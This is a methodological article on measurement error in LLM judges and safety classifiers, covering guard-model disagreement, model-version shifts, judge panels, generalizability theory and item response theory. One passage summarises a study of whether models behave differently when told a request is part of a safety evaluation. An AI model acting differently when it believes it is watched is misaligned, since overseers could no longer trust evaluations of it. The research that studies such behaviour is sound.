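*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions, which differed in the documents supplied with the question. Three guard models judged every answer: Llama Guard 3, the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The table gives the percentage of answers each guard model flagged, overall and in four of the 20 categories.

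| Category | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 | 19.8 |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 | 13.0 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 | 21.5 |
| Assault and battery | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 | 21.2 |

The overall flag rates are fairly close but differ more within categories. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. Together with the flag rates, these values imply that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma gave the same verdict on about 86% of answers, but ShieldGemma flagged only about 60% of the answers that Llama Guard flagged.

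Differences in the policies probably explain much of this. ShieldGemma judged each answer against four rules, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None of them mentions fraud. Llama Guard used a longer list of hazards that includes non-violent crimes. Policy coverage explains the assault results less convincingly, because Llama Guard flagged a third as many answers as ShieldGemma even though its list includes violent crime.

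These answers would pass a release threshold of 15% under Llama Guard and fail it under the other two guards. But Indira Saravanan and Fraser found similar broad trends across conditions whichever guard they used, so a team that only wants to know which of two systems is safer may depend less on the choice of guard.

### Topics, instructions and the same written criteria

Burnat and Davidson (2026) found a larger disagreement in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, which studies whether models behave differently when told that a request is part of a safety evaluation. They collected 5,040 responses from six models to 20 tasks. Their main judge, Qwen2.5-32B, looked for "harmful compliance", meaning that the response provided the harmful information requested. Llama Guard 3 then judged the same responses for unsafe content. Kappa between the two judges was 0.42 on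 one model's responses, between 0.03 and 0.24 on four others', and −0.24 on Llama 3.1 70B's, which is worse than chance.

The researchers' explanation is that Qwen judged whether the model had helped with a harmful task, while Llama Guard judged whether the text contained unsafe material. Llama Guard flagged refusals such as "I can't help you make a firearm untraceable", apparently because they named the topic. It also flagged 45% of empty responses, probably because of the user's request, but Burnat and Davidson overrode those verdicts.

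The contrast between topics and usable instructions doesn't explain every disagreement. Qwen flagged general accounts of lock-picking technique as harmful compliance, but Llama Guard passed them because they weren't direct instructions. On the 840 responses from OLMo 3 Instruct, most disagreements were over responses that only Llama Guard flagged. Qwen flagged 48 responses and Llama Guard flagged 124, with a kappa of 0.42. Together, these figures imply that both flagged 40 responses, only Qwen flagged 8, and only Llama Guard flagged 84.

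The choice of judge changed one of the study's conclusions. Under Qwen's labels, the effect of evaluation framing on harmful compliance differed significantly between OLMo 3 Instruct and three of the four other chat models. Under Llama Guard's labels, the effect differed significantly between OLMo 3 Instruct and only one of them. Because each judge had its own prompt and policy, we can't tell how much the two judges would have disagreed if both had been given the same definition.

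*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbot safety for people with psychosis, did hold the standard constant. It used seven yes-or-no criteria written with clinicians, such as whether a response validates the user's delusion. Two human raters applied them to 64 chatbot responses, reached a kappa of 0.80, and settled their differences by discussion. Three models then applied the same criteria. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.51 to 0.70.

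A good deal of disagreement therefore remained even when every model had the same written criteria, and agreement was much lower on some criteria than on others. Gemini matched the human consensus perfectly on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but the majority verdict of the three models reached a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a response embellished the delusion. Reese and colleagues think this second criterion was too abstract, and a clearer one might help more than a better model.

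### A new version is a new rater

When a provider updates a model, the name may barely change, but the new version may not apply a policy as the old one did. The best evidence comes from Sunkavalli's essay-scoring study, which fixed its hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. On Brazilian essays marked from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient of the 12 models scored 30 points above the human reference on average, and the most severe scored 189 points below it. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that chose a model by correlation alone would have missed these differences in severity.

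The study included five pairs of older and newer models. A positive number means that the newer model gave higher marks.

| Change of model | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. The two Sonnet updates produced shifts in opposite directions, so the effect of one update doesn't predict the effect of the next. Sunkavalli accessed every model through a single hosting platform, and some of the shifts may come from the platform's software rather than the models.

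Correcting for Nova Lite's severity removed the average gap between its marks and the human reference, but not the disagreement about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, meaning that the human reference passed them. After Sunkavalli adjusted Nova Lite's marks using 100 human-scored essays, wrongful fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%.

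The point values don't carry over to policy classifiers. They didn't carry over between marking guides either. When the models gave the same Brazilian essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones, severity moved by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations, depending on the model. Essay marks are also spread across the scale, so a shift of 100 points changes many results, whereas most messages on a platform score far from the threshold. If an update raises every score by 0.1 and 0.5% of messages had scores just below the threshold, only those messages change verdict, but at a system gate that raises the violation rate from 1.8% to 2.3%.

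*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) replicated *HateBench*, a test of hate speech detectors. It assessed nine detectors and found that newer versions performed broadly as the originals had. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding concerns overall performance, which can stay level while many individual verdicts change. A language model also labelled the new test items, which may have added errors.

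The method carries over to policy classifiers. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would reveal four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. A policy classifier needs a more carefully chosen set, because if an update changes 0.5% of verdicts, 20 messages picked at random will show no change about 90% of the time. Borderline messages are more informative than random ones, and scores, where the model provides them, are more informative than verdicts. The operator also has to repeat the rerun and rewording tests, since jitter and sensitivity to wording differ from model to model.

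### When a panel of models helps

If one model can be idiosyncratic, an operator might average the scores of several. How much that helps depends on whether the models make the same errors. Suppose that each of k models has errors with variance s², and that the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[ks^2 + k(k-1)rs^2\right] = \frac{s^2\,(1+(k-1)r)}{k}$$

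The first term in the brackets comes from each model's own errors and the second from the errors that pairs of models share. For three models with unrelated errors (r = 0), the variance falls to s²/3, or 0.33s². If r is 0.6, it falls only to 2.2s²/3, or 0.73s². Adding more models cannot bring the variance below rs², so with r still at 0.6, even a hundred models would give 0.60s². If all the models are too lenient on average, the panel will be too, and the formula leaves out this kind of shared error.

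Majority votes follow the same pattern. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the models are instead all right or all wrong together on 60% of items, and err independently on the rest, r is 0.6 and the majority is right 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 89.6%, or about 84% of the time.

A panel of k models whose errors have an average correlation of r is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated this number for nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but they would almost always have been right if their errors had been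 independent. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items.

Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which human annotators disagreed most, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that the human majority rejected. That can't be the whole explanation, because the figure was also about 2 when the models chose the better of two responses, a task on which they were much more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result, with ten open-weight judges worth 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

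Panels often fail to beat their best member. On Kohli's three sets of items, the panel's accuracy was 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best single model scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. In the psychosis study, the majority verdict reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, against 0.75 for Gemini alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise reports no clear gain from taking the median of several judges. On 82 of 83 items where a specialised model called Jev was confidently wrong, the median of three general models was the same wrong answer. (Agreement that complete may also mean that some of the labels are wrong.)

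Shared errors are only part of the reason. Weaker models can also outvote a stronger one when it is right. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 86.8% of the time. Reese and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Kimi may have weakened their panel in this way.

Still, an operator needs gold labels to pick the best model, and the best model on one small set may not be the best on the next. The three single judges in the psychosis study had an average kappa of 0.66, so a team that picked one at random would, on average, have done worse than the panel. Panels are most useful when their members are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, and when the operator has too few labels to choose between them.

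Panel members also need to judge the same thing. In the study of three guard models, an answer counted as unsafe if at least two guards flagged it. ShieldGemma flagged almost no answers about fraud, so in practice Llama Guard and WildGuard both had to flag an answer for it to count. The panel flagged 13.0% of the fraud answers, fewer than either of those two guards did alone.

### A sample of models or a fixed set

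The uncertainty in a study's results depends partly on whether its models are treated as a fixed set or as a sample from a larger population. The three guards that flagged 14.1%, 16.9% and 19.6% of the same answers have an average flag rate of 16.9%. If these three guards are the only ones of interest, the uncertainty comes only from the choice of questions and answers, and the average is accurate to within one or two percentage points. If they represent all the guards someone might have used, three is a very small sample, and a standard 95% interval for the average over that population runs from about 10% to 24%.

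The case for treating models as a sample is that the choice of model is often incidental. Researchers building a benchmark pick a judge because it is cheap or familiar, and readers take the results to be about the systems tested, whichever judge produced them. Operators also replace models every few months, so a result that holds for only one model soon goes out of date. Gomez and colleagues had an unusually good basis for this approach because they generated their copies by drawing random seeds and could have drawn more.

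Commercial models are harder to treat as a random sample. There are few of them, developers train them on overlapping data, and researchers choose them by price, reputation and availability. If their errors are correlated, an interval that treats them as independent draws will probably be too narrow. The population is also unclear, since next year's models don't exist yet and may differ from this year's in a consistent direction. Kohli resamples the items but keeps the same nine judges, which gives an interval of 2.07 to 2.31 for the effective number of judges, and says that this interval doesn't generalize to other panels.

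An operator who has chosen one model, can pin its version and will test any replacement should treat the model as fixed. The operator then knows how severe the model is and can adjust the threshold to compensate, and disagreement with other models doesn't make the chosen one less reliable. Someone who publishes a violation rate for others to rely on, without tying it to a particular model, is implying that the rate would hold with other models too. Differences between models are then part of the error in the rate, and two or three models are too few to estimate that part well.

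## Splitting the variance among items, wordings, models and reruns

Most of the studies described so far change one condition at a time. Their flip rates can't simply be added together, because a reworded policy may change one model's verdicts but not another's, and every comparison includes some jitter. Generalizability theory analyses several facets at once. Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is the standard reference.

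Generalizability theory treats each verdict as one draw from all the verdicts that acceptable wordings, models and reruns could have produced for the same item. The average of all those verdicts is the item's universe score. A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates how far single verdicts differ from the universe score and how much wordings, models and reruns each contribute to the difference.

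### A design in which everything varies

In a fully crossed design, every model judges every item under every wording, several times. With 200 items, five wordings, three models and three reruns, that takes 9,000 calls. Code "violates" as 1 and "does not violate" as 0, and let X be the verdict on item i under wording w from model m on rerun r:

$$X_{iwmr} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_w + \nu_m + \nu_{iw} + \nu_{im} + \nu_{wm} + \nu_{iwm} + \varepsilon_{iwmr}$$

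Here μ is the overall share of "violates" verdicts, and each later term is a deviation that averages zero. We assume the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of a verdict. The table gives invented variance components.

| Component | Source of the variation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Some items draw more "violates" verdicts than others, whatever the wording or model | 0.060 |
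| Wording | Some wordings produce more flags overall | 0.002 |
| Model | Some models are more severe overall | 0.004 |
| Item × wording | A wording raises flags on some items and not on others | 0.008 |
| Item × model | Models disagree about which items violate the policy | 0.016 |
| Wording × model | A wording makes one model stricter but not another | 0.001 |
| Item × wording × model | A wording changes one model's verdicts on particular items | 0.004 |
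| Rerun | Identical calls give different verdicts | 0.005 |
| Total | | 0.100 |

A classifier's verdicts should vary between items, so the item component is not error. The variance of a yes-or-no verdict is p(1 − p), where p is the share of "violates" verdicts, so a total variance of 0.100 means the classifier flags about 11% of items.

These components also determine the flip rates. The squared difference between two verdicts is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so the expected flip rate is twice the sum of the components that change between the two calls. Repeating a call changes only the rerun term, so jitter is 2 × 0.005, or 1%. Rewording the policy for the same model changes five terms (wording, its three interactions, and rerun), so the flip rate is 2 × 0.020, or 4%. Changing the model under the same wording gives 6%. Changing both gives 8% rather than 10%, because adding the two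 separate rates double-counts jitter and the terms that involve both wording and model.

### The relative and absolute coefficients

The *generalizability coefficient*, written Eρ², is the relative coefficient. It counts as error only what can change the order of the items:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_{iw} + \sigma^2_{im} + \sigma^2_{iwm} + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}$$

For a single verdict with the components above, this is 0.060 / 0.093, or 0.645. A wording that raises every item's chance of a flag by the same amount does not change it.

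The *index of dependability*, Φ (phi), is the absolute coefficient. It also counts the overall effects of wording and model, and the interaction between them:

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_w + \sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{iw} + \sigma^2_{im} + \sigma^2_{wm} + \sigma^2_{iwm} + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}$$

This is 0.060 / 0.100, or 0.60. Φ is the right coefficient for a gate with a fixed threshold, because a stricter wording or a more severe model pushes extra items over the threshold even if their order stays the same. The relative coefficient suits a team that sends the 100 highest-scoring messages to human reviewers each day, regardless of how high those scores are.

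Φ for a single verdict is closely related to the agreement coefficients. Two verdicts on the same item, from a different wording and a different model, disagree 8% of the time. If the verdicts were unrelated to the items, they would disagree 2p(1 − p) of the time, or 20%. Scott's pi is then 1 − 0.08/0.20 = 0.60, the same as Φ. Φ therefore depends on prevalence just as pi and kappa do.

Φ also depends on which conditions the researcher wants to generalize over. An operator who has settled on one model can treat that model's tendency on each item as part of the universe score. On average over models, the item and item × model components then both count as signal, and Φ becomes 0.076 / 0.096, or 0.79. Φ is higher because differences between models no longer count as error, not because the classifier is more consistent.

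### Estimating the components

The oldest method works from averages. In the design with 9,000 calls, each item has 45 verdicts. With the components above, the expected variance of the 200 item averages is

$$\sigma^2_i + \frac{\sigma^2_{iw}}{5} + \frac{\sigma^2_{im}}{3} + \frac{\sigma^2_{iwm}}{15} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{45} = 0.0673$$

This is slightly larger than the true item component of 0.060, because averaging over only five wordings and three models doesn't remove all of the interaction variance. The overall wording and model effects don't contribute, because the same models rated every item with the same wordings.

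To remove the excess, the researcher calculates a *mean square* for each source of variation. The mean square for items is the variance of the item averages multiplied by 45, and the others come from the wording averages, the item-by-wording averages and so on, after removing the simpler effects that each contains. For W wordings, M models and R reruns, the item component is

$$\hat\sigma^2_i = \frac{MS_i - MS_{iw} - MS_{im} + MS_{iwm}}{WMR}$$

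With the invented components, the expected mean squares give (3.029 − 0.089 − 0.257 + 0.017) / 45 = 0.060. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI systems, presents this as the method of moments, in which the researcher sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves the equations. The method doesn't require the effects to be normally distributed.

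Separating the three-way interaction from rerun variance requires more than one call for each combination of item, wording and model. With a single verdict, we can't tell whether the model reads that combination in an unusual way or happened to return the rarer answer. Each repeat must also produce a new reply. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a study of language-model judges in which the service relaying the calls stored and reused earlier replies. At first, 99.8% of the repeated cells were byte-for-byte copies, which made the rerun variance look like zero.

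Most researchers now fit a mixed model instead. This estimates all the components together, usually by restricted maximum likelihood, which accounts for the uncertainty in the averages. Mixed models handle missing cells better, such as those left by unreadable replies, and let the researcher treat some facets as random and others as fixed. When the data are complete and every facet is random, the two methods give the same results as long as no estimate is negative.

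### Three judges on 141 safety items

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the most detailed decomposition of the variance in safety verdicts. Four AI systems answered 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 categories of hazard, which gave 141 items after Messing dropped three refusals. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then each judged every item safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

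Depending on the version, the paper breaks down either the variance of a single verdict or the variance of the average score, which here is the share of all items judged safe.

| Component | Share for a single verdict | Share for the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge (overall severity) | about 0.8% | 43.8% |
| Item, within a hazard category | 18% | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 44% | 16.7% |
| Wording × judge | about 1.1% | 12.4% |
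| Wording | close to 0% | under 0.5% |
| Rerun and anything left over | 28% | close to 0% |

Three of the single-verdict figures (for judge, wording × judge and wording) are worked back from the shares for the average.

The two columns differ because averaging shrinks some components far more than others. The average covers 141 items and three judges, so it divides the item × judge component by 423 but the judge component only by 3. Rerun noise almost disappears because the average includes many thousands of calls. A judge that is slightly more severe than the others shifts the whole safe rate, no matter how many items the researcher adds. The judge's overall severity therefore accounts for 43.8% of the variance in the safe rate but less than 1% of the variance in an individual verdict.

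For an item gate, the single-verdict column matters more. Its largest entry is disagreement about which items are safe, and an operator can't remove that disagreement by adjusting a threshold. For a system gate, severity matters more, although Messing's safe rate pools the responses of four systems and so isn't any single system's score.

A small number of items produced most of these results. About 94% of verdicts were "safe", and the judges were unanimous on most items. According to Messing, the variance split is driven by the borderline 6%, where judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. If that figure refers to items, it is eight or nine of them. No single judge was responsible, since the item × judge share of a single verdict's variance stayed between 33% and 45% when Messing left out each judge in turn.

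Messing also tested whether the disagreement came from mixing stronger and weaker judges, by giving 24 of the items to three sets of three models. The item × judge share was 23.8% for the original judges, 28.3% for three open-weight models, and 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Messing concludes that differences in ability don't explain the disagreement. The results support this, but 24 items would contain only one or two borderline cases at the rate above. The original judges' share also fell from 44% to 24% when the sample shrank, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

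### Why wording mattered more in Zhang's study

Zhang found a 24-point range when one judge assessed DeepSeek V3's responses under 12 prompts, yet the wording share in the table is below 0.5%. This is partly because the share covers only the effect a wording has on all judges alike. Messing's standard error of 0.014 for the safe rate, combined with the shares in the table, implies that changing the wording moves the safe rate of an average judge by less than 0.3 percentage points (as a standard deviation). For any one judge, the wording × judge component adds a shift of about 2.5 points, in directions that differ between judges. A study with a single judge can't separate these two effects, so both appear as an effect of wording.

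Messing's 2.5 points is still well below Zhang's result, a standard deviation of 8.8 points in DeepSeek V3's harmful rate across the 12 prompts. (The range of 12 values is usually around three times their standard deviation.) Two other differences between the studies probably contribute. First, Messing's wordings were a language model's paraphrases of one original instruction, and Messing calls the resulting estimate a lower bound. Zhang's prompts were written independently and differed in more than wording. Second, few of Messing's items were borderline, whereas Zhang's included the disputed copyright cases. In Zhang's study, the standard deviation was only 0.7 points for GPT-4.1, which had few harmful responses under any prompt.

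Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require running Zhang's prompts with several judges on the same responses. Zhang ran a supplementary experiment with three judges, but each judge received different prompts. The last column below gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on the same prompts in the main experiment. All rates are averages over the six systems tested.

| Judge | Prompts it received | Harmful rate | Sonnet's rate on those prompts |
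|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claim by claim, wordings 1 and 2 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | Whole response, wordings 1 and 2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| GLM-5 | All four types, wording 3 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

Zhang acknowledges that the design doesn't cleanly separate the judge from the prompt, so GLM-5 may not be the most severe judge even though its configurations gave systematically higher harmful rates. GLM-5 received only the third wordings, which also made Sonnet stricter, and on those prompts Sonnet flagged more than GLM-5 did. A crossed design, in which every model received every wording, would have avoided the problem.

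### Whether the object is an item or a system

So far the item has been the object of measurement, meaning that differences between items count as signal. That suits an item gate. For a system gate, the object is the AI system under test, and differences between items become part of the error. Anand takes this second approach and notes that earlier applications, including Messing's, kept the item as the object.

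Anand had nine judges score responses from 42 systems, each a combination of a model and a prompt setup, on a scale from 0 to 5. On two widely used sets of questions, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, differences between systems accounted for only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in scores. Most of the rest came from the question, the judge and their interactions, so a single score is a very poor guide to which system is better.

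Zhang's main results can also be analysed this way, with the six systems as objects and the 12 prompts as the only facet. The mean squares are 939 for systems, 111 for prompts and 13.3 for what remains, in squared percentage points. With 12 prompts per system and six systems per prompt, the components are

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{system}} = \frac{939 - 13.3}{12} \approx 77, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{111 - 13.3}{6} \approx 16$$

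and 13 for the interaction mixed with leftover error. For a harmful rate measured under one prompt, the relative coefficient is 77/90, or 0.85, and Φ is 77/107, or 0.72. The prompts are therefore more of a problem for a release threshold than for a ranking. Zhang's own ranking results fit this. The average rank correlation between prompts (Kendall's tau) was 0.89, although GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rates were close, changed places under at least two prompts in 84% of resamples.

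These estimates are rough. Six systems are too few to estimate the variation between systems well, and the statistical model assumes that prompts affect every system by similar amounts, but the amounts differed. The estimates also all depend on a single judge.

Researchers can also split the variance in a model's errors instead of its verdicts. Hardy and Kim did this in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, where 16 models rated transcripts of mathematics lessons. They defined error as the squared gap between each rating and a measure of how much the teacher's students had learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only about 15% of the variance in this error. Most of the rest depended on the transcript and the aspect of teaching being rated, so switching to another model would have done little to reduce the error.

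### Yes-or-no verdicts, few models and negative estimates

The additive model is awkward for yes-or-no verdicts because it can predict a probability below 0 or above 1. The usual alternative is a logistic mixed model, which adds up effects on the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalized linear mixed models, the wider family that includes this one, for AI benchmarks.

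The linear and log-odds scales can give very different variance shares. When Messing refitted the AILuminate data with a logistic model, the item × judge share of the variance in a single verdict rose from 44% to 87%. On the log-odds scale, a change in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 is as large as one from 0.50 to 0.91, so small differences between judges on nearly unanimous items count for much more. Messing warns that the linear shares don't carry over to data with a different proportion of safe items.

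For gates, the probability scale is usually easier to interpret because its components convert directly to flip rates. It also has a sound basis for yes-or-no data. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that the variance of a binary response splits exactly into the variance from effects on its probability and an average of p(1 − p), which is the rerun component. But like a flip rate, this average doesn't show how the variation is spread over the items. A rerun component of 0.005 could come entirely from 2% of the items, each with p at 0.5.

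Most studies also include only a few models, which makes the model component hard to estimate. With three models, the estimate has only two degrees of freedom. If severity were normally distributed, the 95% interval would run from about 0.27 to 39 times the estimate. For the invented estimate of 0.004, the interval is roughly 0.001 to 0.16, and its upper end exceeds the total variance of a verdict. The item × model component looks much more precise because 200 items contribute to it, but it still describes disagreement among those three models. Messing treats the judges' overall severity as fixed. Confidence intervals are also too narrow when a facet has only a few levels. In Messing's simulations, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 80% to 90% of the time, and intervals based on repeated simulation from the fitted model largely fixed this.

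Estimates can also be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. The formulas subtract one mean square from another, so if wording has no overall effect, the estimate will fall below zero by chance about as often as above it. Mixed-model software usually reports zero instead. In a companion study of political ratings, Messing's estimate for wording was 0.000, but its 95% interval extended to 0.018, about a sixth of the residual variance of 0.111. A zero estimate therefore needs an interval before anyone concludes that wording doesn't matter.

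### Item response theory as an alternative

Generalizability theory summarises each facet with a single variance, so it shows how much models differ in severity but not which models are severe. Item response theory, which test developers use to place exam questions and candidates on a common scale, estimates a separate value for each item and each rater.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to seven language-model judges. For a yes-or-no verdict on item j under prompt p, their model becomes

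$$P(\text{violates}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_p))}$$

In policy terms, θ is how serious the violation appears to the judge, β is the seriousness at which the judge has a 50% chance of flagging it, and α is how sharply the prompt separates items on either side of that point. With α at 2 and β at 1, an item with θ = 1 has a 50% chance of being flagged and an item with θ = 2 has an 88% chance. A stricter prompt, with β at 0.5 and α still at 2, raises the first item's chance to 73%. A vaguer prompt, with α at 0.5 and β still at 1, lowers the second item's chance to 62%.

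Choi and colleagues gave each judge an original prompt and three altered copies, with typing errors, extra line breaks or substituted synonyms. All four prompts share the same value of θ for each item, but each has its own α and thresholds. From the fitted model, the researchers calculate a marginal reliability:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the estimated } \theta}{\text{variance of the estimated } \theta + \text{average uncertainty in } \theta}$$

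Choi and colleagues accept a judge if ρ is above 0.7 and if a second measure, the variation between prompts in how tightly items with the same rating cluster, is below 10%. In this part of the method, they estimate θ, which they call the item's genuine quality, from one judge's own ratings, so a high ρ is evidence that the judge is consistent, not that its ratings are valid. The second measure doesn't show how many verdicts a change of prompt would alter. The test covers only small edits to the prompt, because they regard a full rewrite as a new instrument that needs its own test.

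The *many-facet Rasch model* is closer to the crossed design above. It fixes α at the same value throughout and adds a term for each facet. For a policy classifier it could be written as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{violates})}{P(\text{does not violate})} = \theta_i - \beta_m - \gamma_w$$

where β is the leniency of model m and γ the leniency of wording w. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a model of this type for language models that rate comments on a ten-item survey, with a severity for every rater and a difficulty for every survey item. An operator who replaces one classifier with another could use the severity estimates to see which is stricter and by how much, which a variance component doesn't show.

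The simple form of the model leaves out interactions, so it assumes that a severe language model is equally severe on every item (on the log-odds scale). In Messing's data, however, the largest component of the variance in a single verdict was disagreement between judges about particular items. Under the Rasch approach, that disagreement appears as poor fit. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) studies what is left after fitting such models to see whether the items that remain hard to judge are the same for language models and human annotators.

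Stanford AIMS Lab combines the two approaches by adding an interaction term to the Rasch model and then splitting the variance on the log-odds scale. The same fit gives both individual severities and variance components, but estimating the interaction requires repeated calls, and the variance shares are subject to the same distortion near 0 and 1 as Messing's logistic results.

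## Choosing how many wordings, models and reruns to average

Averaging several verdicts on the same item gives a steadier result than using one, but every extra call costs money. A decision study, or D-study, uses the variance components from a G-study to predict how reliable a planned design would be. It divides each error component by the number of conditions averaged, then recalculates the coefficient.

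### Nine calls spent in different ways

Suppose a design uses n_w wordings, n_m models and n_r reruns, and every model judges the item under every wording. The error variance of the average verdict is

$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2_w + \sigma^2_{iw}}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{im}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{wm} + \sigma^2_{iwm}}{n_w n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_w n_m n_r}$$

and Φ is σ²_i / (σ²_i + σ²_Δ). In the invented example from the previous section, the item component is 0.060. The four numerators are 0.010 for wording, 0.020 for model, 0.005 for the terms that involve both, and 0.005 for reruns. For a single call they add up to 0.040, which gives a Φ of 0.60.

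Nine reruns of one configuration shrink only the last term:

$$0.010 + 0.020 + 0.005 + \frac{0.005}{9} = 0.0356, \qquad \Phi = \frac{0.060}{0.0956} = 0.63$$

Nine calls spread over three wordings and three models shrink every term:

$$\frac{0.010}{3} + \frac{0.020}{3} + \frac{0.005}{9} + \frac{0.005}{9} = 0.0111, \qquad \Phi = \frac{0.060}{0.0711} = 0.84$$

The table adds some other designs.

| Design | Calls per item | Error variance | Φ |
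|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 0.0400 | 0.60 |
| One configuration, nine reruns | 9 | 0.0356 | 0.63 |
| Nine wordings, one model | 9 | 0.0222 | 0.73 |
| One wording, nine models | 9 | 0.0133 | 0.82 |
| Three wordings, three models, all combinations | 9 | 0.0111 | 0.84 |
| Three models, each with its own wording | 3 | 0.0133 | 0.82 |

The design in the last row reduces error the most per call. Each of its three calls uses a new model and a new wording, so every error component falls to a third of its original size. The pilot still needs to be fully crossed.

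Reruns help little here because jitter is only an eighth of the error. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in real data, with about 13 times as much variance between judges as between two runs of one judge. Reruns help more when jitter is larger.

### Why more items don't fix the choice of wording or model

A system gate depends on the violation rate, which averages over n_i items as well. The error variance of that rate is

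$$\frac{\sigma^2_w}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{wm}}{n_w n_m} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left[\sigma^2_i + \frac{\sigma^2_{iw}}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{im}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{iwm}}{n_w n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_w n_m n_r}\right]$$

The number of items divides only the terms in the brackets. A larger test set therefore gives a more precise estimate of the rate under one wording and model, but does not bring that estimate closer to the average rate over all wordings and models.

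In the invented example, one model with one wording and 200 items gives a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. Increasing the test set to 1,800 items lowers it only to 8.4. Using the same 1,800 calls on 200 items, with three wordings and three models, lowers it to 5.0. A team that used one configuration on 1,800 items and counted only the error from sampling items would calculate a standard error of 0.7 points, which is far too small if the rate is meant to apply to other configurations.

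Messing shows the consequences with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. Ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the target reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra comparisons narrowed the interval around that judge and prompt's result, which often differed noticeably from the target.

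### Cost and precision on AILuminate

Messing also used the variance components from the AILuminate safety data to project the standard error of 360 possible designs. The starting design had 141 items, one prompt, one judge and no reruns.

| Design | Cost | Projected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 141 items, one prompt, one judge | 1 | Baseline |
| Fewer items, more judges | 1 | 9% lower |
| 141 items, three prompts, three judges | 9 | 49% lower |
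| 141 items, five prompts, three judges, eight reruns | 120 | About 5% below the previous row |

The full design in the last row still has only three judges, so the extra calls don't reduce the largest source of error. Given the shares in the previous section, three judges with a single prompt would lower the standard error by roughly 40% at three times the baseline cost. That is probably the better choice for a team on a tight budget.

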